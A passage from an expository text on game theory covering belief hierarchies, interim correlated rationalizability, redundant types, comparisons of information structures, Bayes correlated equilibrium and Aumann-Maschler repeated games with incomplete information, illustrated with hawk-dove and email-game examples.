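According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, experiments by Heinemann and colleagues (2009) and Elbittar and colleagues (2014) strongly support the global-game prediction. This does not have to mean that people carry out the deletion in their heads, through dozens of levels of belief. Morris and Shin point out that a player in a symmetric two-action global game can find the right action in a single step, by assuming that the other player is equally likely to take either action and choosing the best reply.

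The email game has no such shortcut when messages are reliable and the count is high. In the version above, a player with a count of 20 needs 21 rounds of deletion to conclude that it must hold back. A player who stops after four or five rounds cannot yet rule out attacking, and if both stop there, they may well attack together and earn 0.4 each.

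## When two types must behave alike

In the email game, two types can have the same beliefs through 20 orders and still have to take opposite actions. If their beliefs match at every order, the same actions are rationalizable for both types in every game. They may still choose different actions, and in equilibrium they may earn different payoffs, because a signal that is uninformative alone can be very informative when combined with another player's.

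### Building a belief hierarchy

A player's first-order belief assigns a probability to each state of the world. The second-order belief is a joint distribution over the state and the other player's first-order belief, the third-order belief is a joint distribution over the state and the other player's first two orders, and so on. The orders must be coherent, meaning that each implies the same probabilities as the orders below it.

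In the earlier hawk-dove example, where injury costs 4 or 12, player 2 never sees the cost. Its hierarchy nevertheless depends on what player 1 sees:

| Player 2's belief | Nobody sees the cost | Only player 1 sees the cost |
|---|---|---|
| First order | The cost is equally likely to be 4 or 12 | The same |
| Second order | Player 1 also thinks 4 and 12 equally likely | Either the cost is 4 and player 1 is certain of it, or it is 12 and player 1 is certain of that, with equal probability |

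The two hierarchies differ from the second order on, which is why player 2 was less likely to play hawk when only player 1 saw the cost.

Each of Harsanyi's types has a belief about the state and the other players' types, so we can work out a hierarchy of beliefs from any type. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built a universal type space, a single collection of types that contains every coherent hierarchy. Under some technical conditions, every other type space maps into it. But this space is very large. Gossner and Veiel (2026) point out in *Strategic Type Spaces* that even with only two states, a first-order belief can be any number between 0 and 1, a second-order belief is a distribution over the states and that interval, and the complexity grows with each order.

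### Interim correlated rationalizability

*Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) introduces the version of rationalizability that fits these hierarchies, usually called ICR. "Interim" means that players choose after receiving their private information.

Every type starts with all its actions. In each round, a type keeps an action only if it is a best reply to some forecast, which is a joint distribution over the other player's type, the state and the other player's action. Let π(t′, θ | t) be the probability that type t gives to state θ and to the other player having type t′. A forecast ν has to meet two conditions:

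- It agrees with the type's own beliefs, so that adding up ν(t′, θ, b) over all the other player's actions b gives π(t′, θ | t).
- It gives positive probability to type t′ taking action b only if t′ still had b after the previous round.

The actions that survive every round are the type's ICR actions. Suppose again that only player 1 sees the cost of injury. In round 1, player 1 drops dove if it sees a cost of 4, because hawk gives a higher payoff against either action. If it sees a cost of 12, it keeps both actions, and so does player 2. In round 2, player 2 must forecast hawk at a cost of 4. If it also forecasts hawk at 12, it expects -1 from hawk and 0 from dove. If it forecasts dove at 12, it expects 3.5 from hawk and 1.5 from dove. Player 2 therefore keeps both actions, and the deletion stops.

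"Correlated" means that a forecast may link the other player's action to the state even if that player cannot see the state. When nobody sees the cost, player 2 may forecast that player 1 will play hawk exactly when the cost is 4. Player 2's expected payoff is then 3.5 from hawk and 1.5 from dove. Or it may forecast that player 1 will play hawk exactly when the cost is 12, and then both actions have an expected payoff of 1.5. Player 1 plays hawk half the time in both forecasts.

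Dekel and colleagues defend this freedom by extending an argument Aumann made about games with several players. Player 2 does not know what will lead player 1 to choose one surviving action over another, so it has no particular reason to think this unknown cause is unrelated to everything else it doesn't know, including the cost of injury.

This freedom can have odd results, as they show with a bet on a fair coin that neither player has seen. If both players bet, the coin determines which one wins 3 from the other. Betting also costs 1, whether or not the other player bets. A player who thinks the other's choice is unrelated to the coin expects to lose 1 by betting. Yet betting survives every round of deletion, because each player may forecast that the other will bet exactly when the coin favours the forecaster. Under this forecast, a bet is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 1, an average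 gain of 0.5.

ICR assumes nothing beyond rationality and the players' stated beliefs. Dekel and colleagues proved that the ICR actions are exactly the ones players might take if everyone maximizes their expected payoff, everyone is certain that everyone does, and so on without end.

### Same hierarchy, same ICR actions

Their main theorem is that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same ICR actions in every game, even if the types come from different type spaces. The proof goes round by round. In round 1, a forecast may assign any action to the other player in each state, so which actions survive depends only on the type's beliefs about the state. In round 2, it depends on the type's beliefs about the state and about which of the other player's actions survived round 1, which depends only on the other player's first-order belief. The type's second-order belief therefore determines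 which actions survive round 2, and in general its first k orders of belief determine which survive round k.

The converse also holds, and Gossner and Veiel include it when they cite the theorem. If two types have different hierarchies, their ICR actions differ in at least one game. We can see why by offering the types bets. Suppose one type thinks a state has probability 0.6 and another thinks it has probability 0.7. Given a choice between a sure 0.65 and a prize of 1 if the state occurs, only the second type will bet. If the types differ only at the second order, we can separate them with a further bet on both the state and the other player's choice in a bet like this one.

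Two types with the same ICR actions can still act differently. In the running hawk-dove example, everyone knows the payoffs, so an owner and an intruder have the same belief hierarchy. Hawk and dove are both ICR actions for each of them, but under the bourgeois rule the owner plays hawk and the intruder plays dove.

The theorem forces two types to act alike only if a single action survives. In that case they act alike in every equilibrium, because any action a type takes in an equilibrium is also an ICR action. If we dealt coloured cards to the players in the email game, with any correlation between the cards, a player with a count of 20 would still have to hold back, as long as the cards didn't change the players' belief hierarchies about the state.

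Cases where only one action survives are also easier to find in games with strategic complementarities, where a player gains more from a higher action when others also choose higher actions. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) extended ICR to populations so large that no individual affects the total in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*. They found that such a game with strategic complementarities has a unique equilibrium if and only if each player has only one ICR action for each belief.

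### Two signs and a state

When several actions survive, two pairs of players with the same hierarchies can have very different prospects. A clear example uses a type space from Ely and Pęski's *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (2006). Each player independently draws a sign, +1 or -1, with equal probability. The state is the product of the two signs, and each player sees only their own.

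A player who sees +1 knows that the state equals the other player's sign, and a player who sees -1 knows that it is the opposite. The other player's sign could be either, so both types think the two states equally likely, are certain that the other player thinks so too, and so on at every higher order. Two players who received no signs, and knew only that the states were equally likely, would have the same belief hierarchies.

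Each player now chooses +1 or -1, and both receive a payoff of 1 if the product of their actions equals the state and 0 otherwise. Morris and Ui's first example uses the same game.

| | Players with signs | Players without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability each player gives to state +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ICR actions | Both | Both |
| Highest equilibrium payoff | 1 each | 1/2 each |

If each player with a sign plays that sign, the product of their actions always equals the state. Players without signs must choose their actions independently of the state, so the product equals the state only half the time. Sharing a public coin or consulting a mediator would not help them unless the mediator knew something about the state.

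Signs make the higher payoff possible but do not guarantee it. Ignoring the signs is also an equilibrium, as it is with a mediator's advice, and each player then earns 1/2.

ICR treats the two pairs alike because it already allows players to forecast the correlation that the signs would create. A player without a sign may forecast that the other player's action will happen to match the state, and so expect to earn 1 by playing +1, although no equilibrium gives such players more than 1/2.

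### When forecasts may not depend on the state

Ely and Pęski used a stricter concept, which Dekel and colleagues call interim independent rationalizability. It requires a player to treat the other player's action as independent of the state, given the other player's type. With this restriction, signs can change which actions are rationalizable. In their game, the players again try to match in one state and differ in the other, but each can also take a safe action worth 0. A player who takes a risk loses 10 if the attempt fails or if the other player plays safe.

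Without signs, a risky action succeeds at most half the time, so its average payoff is at most -4.5 and only the safe action is rationalizable. With signs, all three actions are rationalizable, and in one equilibrium the players take the risky actions and earn 1 every time.

The signals can be less reliable than this. In a similar example from Dekel and colleagues, the two players' signals together point to the right state only two thirds of the time. With these signals, player 1 is still willing to give up a safe payoff of 0.6 for a chance at 1, which an uninformed player would not do under the stricter concept.

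Ely and Pęski also describe players who each see a number between -1 and 1. The two numbers always have the same absolute value, and their signs are related to the state as before. All three actions are rationalizable as long as the numbers are not 0, however small they are. At 0 the numbers have no signs, and only the safe action is rationalizable. An analyst who measured the players' beliefs almost perfectly could still be unable to tell whether the risky actions were rationalizable.

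To find out what else an analyst needs to know, Ely and Pęski asked what a player would believe about the state if it learned everything the other player knew. A player with a sign would become certain of one state or the other, with equal probability. A player without a sign would learn nothing and stay at 1/2. Ely and Pęski built a new hierarchy from how likely the player thinks each of these hypothetical beliefs is, what it believes about the other player's hypothetical beliefs, and so on. They proved that in two-player games, two types have the same rationalizable actions, in the stricter sense, in every game if and only if they have the same new hierarchy. Types with the signs +1 and -1 have the same new hierarchy, while a type with no sign has a different one.

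Even this longer description does not determine equilibrium behaviour. In a game with known payoffs, players have nothing to learn about the state, so every type has the same trivial hierarchy. But role labels can still change how players behave in equilibrium. Ely and Pęski left open what description would suffice for equilibrium and how to extend their result to more than two players.

Whether to allow free correlation with the state depends on how complete the model is. An analyst who has written down every signal the players could have received has a reason to use the stricter concept. Dekel and colleagues assume instead that a model describes a small part of the world and leaves some links out.

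They also criticize a compromise that lets a player believe the others' actions are related to each other but not to the state. Suppose the coin bet also includes a bystander who has seen the coin and whose actions affect nobody's payoff. Player 1 could then believe that player 2's choice is related to the bystander's, and that the bystander's choice is related to the coin. This would make betting rationalizable again, even though the bystander has no part in the bet.

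The choice makes no difference in some games. Dekel and colleagues list games with strategic complementarities, two-player games in which each player's payoffs depend only on a value that player knows, and any game in which ICR leaves only one action.

### Redundant types

The owner and the intruder in the hawk-dove game are redundant types, and so are the types with signs +1 and -1. Merging the types in either pair would remove the equilibria that depend on the labels or the signs, so "redundant" does not mean that an analyst can merge them without loss.

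Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, argues that such types can change equilibrium predictions only because the players are uncertain about something that the analyst left out of the state. Under a mild condition that he calls separativity, we can add it to the state, and the types are then no longer redundant. In the example with signs, it is enough to add player 1's sign. Player 1 knows this sign, so his two types now have different beliefs about the state. A player 2 who sees +1 knows that player 1's sign equals the original state, while a player 2 who sees -1 knows that they are opposite. The hierarchies of beliefs about the original state alone are unchanged.

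Liu advises using a model without redundant types unless the analyst suspects that the description of what players are uncertain about is wrong.

A later result separates the two ingredients. According to Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, every partition model, a standard way of writing down what players can tell apart, splits into a unique model without redundant types and a unique correlating device that is "individually uninformative". The device sends each player a signal that tells that player nothing on its own. For three of the examples so far, the split is:

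| Example | Model without redundant types | Correlating device |
|---|---|---|
| Role labels in hawk-dove | Everyone knows the payoffs | Makes one player the owner and the other the intruder at random |
| Two signs | Both states are equally likely and nobody knows more | Gives the players the same random sign in state +1 and opposite signs in state -1 |
| Only player 1 sees the cost of injury | Player 1 knows the cost and player 2 doesn't | None |

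Role labels correlate the players' actions with each other, whereas signs also correlate them with the state. A mediator who knows only the payoffs could replace the labels by privately recommending hawk to one player and dove to the other, but a mediator would have to know the state to replace the signs. Ely and Pęski make the same distinction when they note that ordinary correlation between players never adds to a game's correlated equilibria, while the signs do.

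The device is also hard to detect. An observer who compares either player's sign alone with the state will find no relation, however long the record is. The relation appears only when the observer compares both signs together with the state.

A device's value depends on whether the players share interests. Gensbittel and colleagues found that signals have no value in zero-sum games if neither player alone can learn anything from them. In the game above, the same pair of signs doubles both players' payoffs from 1/2 to 1.

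The players may also disagree about a device's odds, and Liu uses this disagreement to explain the gap between the two versions of rationalizability. In the coin bet, each player expects to gain 0.5 by betting. If they agreed on the odds behind all their signals, they could not both expect this, because every bet reduces their combined payoff. At least one of them would expect to lose on average and would do better never to bet. Under ICR, both can bet because each player may imagine a different device.

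### The smallest description for one game

The hierarchies of Mertens and Zamir keep every distinction between types that might matter in some game. An analyst studying a single game can discard most of these distinctions. Gossner and Veiel fix a game with finitely many states, actions and players, and look for the coarsest description of types that still determines which actions survive each round of ICR.

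They prove that there is exactly one such description, which they call the strategic type space. Any other sufficient description makes all the same distinctions, and possibly more. The strategic type space describes each type by the sequence of action sets that the type has left after each round.

Their first example has two players, two actions and two states. One player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the same:

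| | Other player chooses a | Other player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Good state: choose a | 1 | 0 |
| Good state: choose b | 0 | 1 |
| Bad state: choose a | -1 | 0 |
| Bad state: choose b | 0 | 1 |

In the good state, the players want to choose the same action. In the bad state, b's payoff is 1 higher than a's, whatever the other player does. Action a therefore survives a round only if the type thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that the state is good and that the other player still had a after the previous round. Action b always survives, because a player can expect the other to choose b.

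A type that is certain of the bad state drops action *a* in round 1. A type that is certain of the good state, and certain that the other player is certain of the bad state, drops *a* in round 2. A third type, which is certain of the good state and certain that the other player is the second type, drops *a* in round 3, and so on without end. A type that is certain of the good state and thinks this certainty is shared at every order never drops *a*.

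In this game, then, a single fact about a type's infinite hierarchy determines everything: the round in which it drops a, if it ever does. Consider two types with these beliefs:

| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| The state is bad | 30% | 45% |
| The state is good, and the other player drops a in round 1 | 30% | 10% |
| The state is good, and the other player never drops a | 40% | 45% |
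| Chance that the state is good and the other player still has a, before round 1 | 70% | 55% |
| The same chance after round 1 | 40% | 45% |

Both types keep a in round 1 and drop it in round 2, so they have the same place in the strategic type space. Another game could separate them. For example, if we offered a choice between a sure 0.4 and a bet with a prize of 1 in the bad state, only the second type would take the bet.

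A diagram with two nodes represents all possible sequences of action sets in the first game. One node is for types that still have both actions, and the other is for types that have only b. Each round, a type at the first node either stays there or moves to the second, which it can never leave. A finite automaton is a diagram like this one, with finitely many labeled nodes and arrows that show which node can follow which. The labels along a path give a sequence of action sets.

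Gossner and Veiel proved that every finite game has an automaton of this sort for each player. A type's set of actions can only shrink, so a type with n actions can lose some of them in at most n - 1 rounds. The waiting times between these losses can be arbitrarily long, but they affect later rounds in only finitely many ways.

The diagram depends on the payoffs. In the second example, the bad state makes b dominant for player 1 but a dominant for player 2, so the deletions alternate. Player 1 can first be left with only b in an odd round and with only a in an even round, and the reverse holds for player 2. The automaton therefore needs two nodes for types that still have both actions, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds.

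Hawk-dove follows the same pattern if an injury lowers a player's payoff by either 8, as usual, or 4, and hawk is dominant when the loss is 4. Elimination can first leave a player with only hawk in odd rounds and with only dove in even rounds. This is why the player in the earlier example switched actions each time the mistaken belief moved up a level.

We have to record the sequence in which a type's actions are deleted, because the actions left at the end don't show which types dropped an action first. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, a companion paper by Gossner and Veiel (2026), explains this with a version of the email game. In the first example above, every type in the chain that starts with a type certain of the bad state ends with only *b*. Suppose we merged them all into one type, which gives the bad state a probability of 1 per cent and expects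 to meet another of the same type. This type would keep *a* in every round, even though each of the original types had dropped it.

In the companion paper, players share a prior. With two actions, an analyst can then repeat the calculation from the sequences alone. With more actions, types with the same sequence may have beliefs whose average leads to a different sequence, so the analyst may need a few extra labels to distinguish these types.

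The strategic type space may not carry over to the stricter concept that Ely and Pęski used, because sets of actions may not record enough about how a player thinks the others' actions are related. The paper leaves open whether a finite description exists for that concept. The automaton also does not extend directly to games with infinitely many actions or states.

Equilibrium concepts are harder to handle, because outcomes may depend on possible correlations that sets of actions leave out, and because there is no round-by-round deletion from which to build a description. In the game with two signs, both actions survive every round for every type, so the strategic type space has the same entry for players who can earn 1 in equilibrium and players who can earn only 1/2.

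## Comparing information structures and policies

Players with signs and players without them have the same belief hierarchies, but only those with signs can match the state every time. To see this difference, an analyst has to compare whole information structures instead of looking at one type at a time.

### Computing one signal from another

When everyone knows the payoffs, signals only help players coordinate. *Comparison of information structures* (Gossner, 1996) calls one information structure richer than another if, in every game, it allows every correlated equilibrium outcome that the other allows. A richer structure can therefore make every player at least as well off, if the players settle on the right equilibrium.

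Nobody could check every game, but Gossner proved that a test on the signals alone gives the same answer. Each player converts its signal from the richer structure into a signal from the other one, adding private randomness if necessary. The conversion has to meet two conditions:

- The converted signals have the same joint probabilities as the signals they replace.
- A player who remembers its original signal knows no more about the others' converted signals than its own converted signal would tell it.

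For example, a die that both players see is richer than a coin that both see. Each player can read an even number as heads, and a player who knows the number was 4 rather than 6 learns nothing more about the other's reading.

The second condition fails in the three-card version of chicken, where player 1 learns only whether the card is A and player 2 learns only whether it is C. If both players saw the card, they could still work out these partial signals, but on card B each would also know that the other was about to play dove. Seeing the card is therefore not richer than receiving only the partial signals.

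The reverse is also false, so neither structure is richer than the other. Players who see the whole card can take turns being the hawk without ever fighting, for instance by making player 1 the hawk on A and player 2 the hawk on B and C. Players with the partial signals can't do this, because a player 2 who knows only that the card is not C has to choose one action that is the opposite of player 1's on both A and B, so player 1 must do the same on every card.

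### Structures that an analyst can treat as the same

When the state is uncertain, an outcome gives the probability of each combination of state and actions. In *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence* (2013), Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya call two information structures equivalent from a modeler's point of view if they lead to the same equilibrium outcomes. They show that two structures are equivalent exactly when garblings of a certain kind can turn each into the other. The kind depends on the equilibrium concept, because equilibrium concepts differ in how they let players coordinate.

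| Equilibrium concept | Who can add the missing signals | Structures that are equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each player, alone | No signals; a private coin for each player |
| Agent normal-form correlated equilibrium | A mediator who has not seen the players' signals | No signals; a coin that both players see |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | A mediator who has seen the players' signals, but whose messages tell no player anything new about the state or the others' signals | Private cards; the same cards with linked tokens |

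The private coin makes no difference in a Nash equilibrium because players can already toss their own coins. A public coin matters because it lets hawk-dove players take turns, but it stops mattering once a mediator can advise them, because the mediator can toss the coin. In the agent normal-form concept, the mediator prepares a recommendation for every type, and each player learns only the recommendation for its own type.

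The example with tokens needs a new game. Each player gets a card that is equally likely to be red or black, independently of the other's, and sees only its own. Both then choose left or right. If both cards are red, they win 1 each for choosing different sides. Otherwise, they win 1 each for choosing the same side.

Players who always go left win three quarters of the time, and no plan based on the cards alone does better. To win in every case, player 1's choice on black would have to match player 2's choices on both colours, so player 2 would always choose the same side. Player 1's choice on red would then have to match that side when player 2 has black and differ from it when player 2 has red, which is impossible because player 1 can't see player 2's card. A mediator who hasn't seen the cards can only mix plans of this kind, so it can't raise the chance of winning above three quarters.

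A mediator who has seen both cards can toss a coin to pick a side for player 1, then give player 2 the opposite side if both cards are red and the same side otherwise. The players always win, yet each hears "left" or "right" with equal probability whatever the cards are, so neither learns anything about the other's card. Giving the players tokens marked by the same rule adds nothing to what this mediator could already do. Under the other two concepts, the tokens raise the best possible payoff from 3/4 to 1.

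### Public announcements

A public announcement can inform some players and not others, because its meaning depends on what each player already knows. Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, compare outside sources of public information, such as weather forecasters, while holding the players' own information fixed. One source dominates another if, in every game, it can produce exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes as any announcement rule the other might use. Unlike Gossner, they don't count extra equilibria as an advantage, because a forecaster cannot choose which equilibrium the players reach and some may be bad for everyone.

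In their example, two rock bands each decide whether to perform today or tomorrow, and a storm will come on one of those days. The four equally likely cases are T1 and T2, in which the storm comes today, and M1 and M2, in which it comes tomorrow.

| | Cases that it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Band 1 | T1 and M2; T2 and M1 |
| Band 2 | T2 and M2 |
| Forecaster who always knows the day | T1 and T2; M1 and M2 |
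| Forecaster who sometimes knows the day | T1 and M1 |

If both bands know when the storm will come, both perform on the dry day and earn $1 million each. Either forecaster can achieve this by announcing everything it knows. But the forecaster who only sometimes knows the day can also announce only whether the case is numbered 1 or 2. In cases T2 and M2, this tells band 1, but not band 2, which day will be dry. Band 1 then expects $1.8 million and band 2 $450,000, a higher total than when both know the day. The better-informed forecaster can't do this, because any definite statement about the day informs both bands. So if announcements involve no randomness, the forecaster who knows less about the weather dominates.

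This changes if forecasters can add noise. The forecaster who always knows the day can issue a storm warning for today that is right 80 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 to any band that was unsure. The other forecaster must warn equally often in T1 and M1. To give band 1 odds of 4 to 1 in both of its uncertain situations, it would have to warn 16 times as often in T2 as in M2, which would give band 2 odds of 16 to 1. Lagziel and colleagues prove that with noisy announcements and bands informed in this way, a forecaster dominates only if it can tell apart every pair of cases that the other can, which neither forecaster here can do.

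### When more information rules outcomes out

An analyst often knows some of what the players see but can't exclude the possibility that they see more. Bergemann and Morris describe everything that could then happen by extending correlated equilibrium. They imagine a mediator whose recommendations can depend on the state θ as well as on the players' types. Let P(θ, t₁, t₂) be the probability of a state and a pair of types, and σ(a, b | t₁, t₂, θ) the probability that the mediator then recommends a to player 1 and b to player 2. For every type t₁, recommendation a and alternative a′, adding up over b, t₂ and θ must give

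Σ P(θ, t₁, t₂) × σ(a, b | t₁, t₂, θ) × [u(a, b, θ) − u(a′, b, θ)] ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for player 2. A rule σ that meets these obedience constraints is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. There need not be a real mediator, because these rules produce exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium when players see the signals the analyst knows about and possibly others.

Returning to the hawk-dove game in which injury costs 4 or 12 with equal probability, we can calculate how often fights could occur:

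| What players are known to see | Lowest share of fights | Highest share of fights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 78% |
| Player 1 sees the cost | 0% | 72% |
| Both players see the cost | 50% | 67% |

Players who don't know the cost of fighting can avoid every fight by following role labels. If both players always know the cost, hawk is dominant when the cost is 4, so they fight at least half the time.

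The mediator gets the most fights from players who need not know anything about the cost by recommending hawk to both whenever the cost is 4. When the cost is 12, it recommends hawk to both in 5/9 of encounters, and hawk to one and dove to the other in the rest. A player told "hawk" faces another hawk at the low cost with probability 9/16, another hawk at the high cost with probability 5/16, and a dove with probability 2/16. Compared with playing dove, obeying gains the player 1 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and gains 3 in the third. The expected gain is zero, so the player is just willing to obey. A player who could see that the cost was 12 would refuse to fight this often.

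When injury was certain to cost 8, private information could explain fights in at most 60 per cent of encounters. If the cost varies around the same average and players may have learned something about it, private information can explain a rate of 70 per cent. An analyst who observed that rate could therefore no longer conclude that the players had different priors or were failing to choose best replies, unless both players were known to see the cost.

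Bergemann and Morris give an example with one decision-maker. A firm gains 0.55 by investing in a good state and loses 1 by investing in a bad state, and the two states are equally likely. If the firm starts with no information, it might invest in up to 55 per cent of bad states, depending on what it then learns. If it starts with a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, that limit falls to 31 per cent, and the firm must invest in at least 44 per cent of good states. A report that is right 60 per cent of the time leaves both limits as they were with no information, because a favourable report alone would not be enough for the firm to invest.

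*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) ranks information structures for games with several players. Suppose each player receives one signal from structure S and another from structure S′. S is individually sufficient for S′ if the two sets of signals can be related, without changing the probabilities within either structure, so that a player who knows its S signal learns nothing more about the state or the other players' signals from its S′ signal. This is true if and only if, in every game, every Bayes correlated equilibrium outcome under S is also one under S′. With a single player, the ranking is the same as Blackwell's.

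The ranking considers each player's information separately, so it ignores what players would know if they pooled their signals. In the game with two signs, the signs together reveal the state, but neither reveals anything about it alone. The structures with and without signs are therefore individually sufficient for each other. They allow the same Bayes correlated equilibria, since an analyst who allows for unseen signals already allows for the signs. More generally, two structures are individually sufficient for each other exactly when they lead to the same belief hierarchies and differ only in redundant types.

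Information has two effects in games, so its value is ambiguous. It gives players more to base their actions on, which makes new outcomes possible, but it also gives them more reasons to disobey a mediator's recommendations, which rules out other outcomes. Bergemann and Morris note that only the first effect matters when players have identical interests. Bayes correlated equilibrium isolates the second effect, because the mediator can already supply any information that would help.

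### Inferring what players saw from what they did

Whether an observer can infer a player's information from its actions depends on the payoffs. Suppose the prize is 6, injury costs 10 or 14 with equal probability, and player 1 always plays hawk. Player 2 plays dove whether or not it sees the cost, so its actions don't reveal which information structure it has. If the prize rises to 11, a player 2 who sees a cost of 10 plays hawk, for an expected payoff of 0.5. One who can't see the cost still plays dove, because it would expect to lose 0.5 by playing hawk.

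*Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (Miyashita, 2026) studies large populations whose best replies are linear and whose signals are normally distributed. In this setting, even an observer who sees the state and everyone's actions cannot generally recover the information structure. Any pattern of equilibrium behaviour could have come from a "canonical" structure, in which each agent sees a single number that combines the state with noise. Only one canonical structure fits the data, but many structures that are more complicated may fit equally well.

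The difficulty comes from agents responding to each other. In Miyashita's running example, very many firms choose their output without knowing demand, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose each firm sees two equally accurate reports of demand, one private and one public, and the error in each has the same variance as demand itself. A firm then gives its private report twice as much weight as the public one, because a high public report also leads its rivals to produce more.

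The firms would behave the same way if each saw only one number, twice the private report plus the public report. This number removes 64 per cent of the variance in demand, while the two separate reports remove 67 per cent. The canonical structure therefore understates what the firms know. Miyashita proves that it always gives a lower bound on how informative the signals are, and that the bound is exact if the agents don't affect each other.

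The missing information matters when payoffs change. If the government takes half of each firm's revenue in tax, firms respond less to one another, and those with two reports now give the private one only 1.5 times as much weight as the other. Firms that see only the combined number can't change the weights. After the tax, the variance of total output is about 5.5 per cent higher with two reports than with the combined number, although the two cases were identical before. An observer who had estimated the canonical structure could still use it to put a lower limit on the variance of total output after the tax.

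### Opponents who call for the same reply

A player responding to another agent may not need to know what information that agent acts on, or even exactly how it behaves. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver who needs to know which side of the road others use but not where they are going. They call two policies of the other players strategically equivalent for a given player if that player has the same set of best responses to both.

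Their example is a game in which two players always receive the same payoff:

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Player Y can mix its three actions in infinitely many ways, but these mixes fall into only three groups according to player X's best responses. X's only best response is A if Y plays D less than half the time, and B if Y plays D more than half the time. At exactly half, both are best responses. Lauffer and colleagues prove that such groups are the largest a player can form without becoming unsure of its best responses. X can therefore respond optimally knowing only which group Y's policy belongs to.

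A best response can still earn different payoffs against policies in the same group. In the running hawk-dove game, dove is the best reply to both earlier opponents, who played hawk with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, but it earns 0.6 against the first and 0.3 against the second. Lauffer and colleagues also define a "valued" equivalence, which requires each best response to earn the same against both policies. Always playing C and mixing only C and E are equivalent in this stronger sense, because A earns 1 against either.

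The stronger version matters when the player has an earlier decision to make. If the player could take a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 instead of entering the contest, it would enter against the less aggressive opponent and stay out against the more aggressive one. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm for games with several stages therefore tracks payoffs while determining which policies are equivalent. They applied it to *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game that researchers use to test coordination.

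Both kinds of equivalence depend on the responding player's payoffs. If the cost of injury in hawk-dove falls from 8 to 7, dove is a best reply only to opponents who play hawk at least 6/7 (about 86 per cent) of the time. The best reply is then hawk against the opponent who plays hawk 80 per cent of the time, but still dove against the one who plays it 90 per cent of the time, although neither has changed its policy.

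### Merging models of another agent

The planning method mentioned earlier, which merges models of another agent that lead to the same behaviour, uses a stricter test called behavioural equivalence. Merging models does not make the plan worse if they predict the same actions after every sequence of observations that could arise during the planning period, but it can if they agree only on the next action.

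Suppose the other agent is in a hawk-dove contest with an opponent who always plays hawk. The prize is 6 and injury costs 4 or 12. Fighting pays 1 at the low cost and -3 at the high cost, so the agent fights only if it thinks the low cost is more than 75 per cent likely. Before each later contest, it may receive an independent report of the cost that is right 80 per cent of the time. The planner has three models of the agent, with different initial beliefs:

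| Initial probability of the low cost | Action now | After one report of a low cost | After two such reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Dove | 80%: hawk | 94%: hawk |
| 20% | Dove | 50%: dove | 80%: hawk |
| 10% | Dove | 31%: dove | 64%: dove |

All three models predict the same action now. If the planner merged them and kept the 50 per cent model, it would be certain that the agent would fight after one favourable report, even though the other two models predict a retreat. The planner can safely merge the 20 and 10 per cent models if its plan allows for only one report, but their predictions differ after a second.

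A new source of information can also make the two models predict different actions. If the agent unexpectedly received a report that was right 95 per cent of the time, a single favourable result would raise its belief to 83 per cent in the 20 per cent model and 68 per cent in the 10 per cent model, so only the first would predict a fight. A planner that had kept both beliefs could work this out. A planner that had merged the models would have only one of the beliefs and a list of actions for the observations it expected, so it couldn't recover how the other model would have responded.

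## Repeated games in which acting on information reveals it

In a game played once, a player can use private information freely, because the game is over by the time its action reveals anything. If the same players meet again, the opponent can work out what the player knew and take advantage of it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s and found exactly how much of its information a player should use in a long conflict.

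### The Aumann-Maschler model

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out the model, in which two players repeatedly play a zero-sum game. Each possible state has its own payoff table, and chance picks the state once, before the first round. Only player 1 learns the state, while player 2 knows the probability of each state. In each round the players choose actions at the same time and then see each other's choices. Player 2 does not see the payoffs, which could reveal the state. Player 1 wants the highest average payoff over many rounds.

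Let there be two states, a and b, and let p be the probability that player 2 gives to state a. If player 1 ignores what it knows and acts the same way in both states, player 2 learns nothing about the state from its actions. The game is then equivalent to one with a single payoff table, the average of the two states' tables with weights p and 1 - p. Let u(p) be the value of this average game.

Player 1 can also disclose part of what it knows by choosing its first action with probabilities that depend on the state. Player 2 then revises its belief. Player 2's possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to p, because player 2 cannot expect in advance to revise its belief in a particular direction. Player 1 can produce any distribution of beliefs that meets this condition. To produce belief q with probability λ, it sends a signal with probability λq/p in state a and λ(1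 - q)/(1 - p) in state b.

If player 1 ignores its information from then on, it earns u(q) per round. The best average it can get in this way is

cav u(p) = max Σ λᵢ u(qᵢ), where the λᵢ add up to 1 and Σ λᵢ qᵢ = p.

The function cav u is the smallest concave function of p that is never below u. We can draw it by bridging every dip in u with a straight line. Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(p) is the long-run value of the game. If the game is long enough, player 1 can guarantee an average payoff as close to this value as we like, and player 2 can stop player 1 from getting noticeably more.

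### When to hide information and when to disclose it

In the first example, the two states are equally likely and player 1 chooses the row:

| | State a, left | State a, right | State b, left | State b, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the players meet only once, player 1 should play top in state a and bottom in state b. Player 2 can't tell which column is dangerous, so player 1 gets 1/2 on average.

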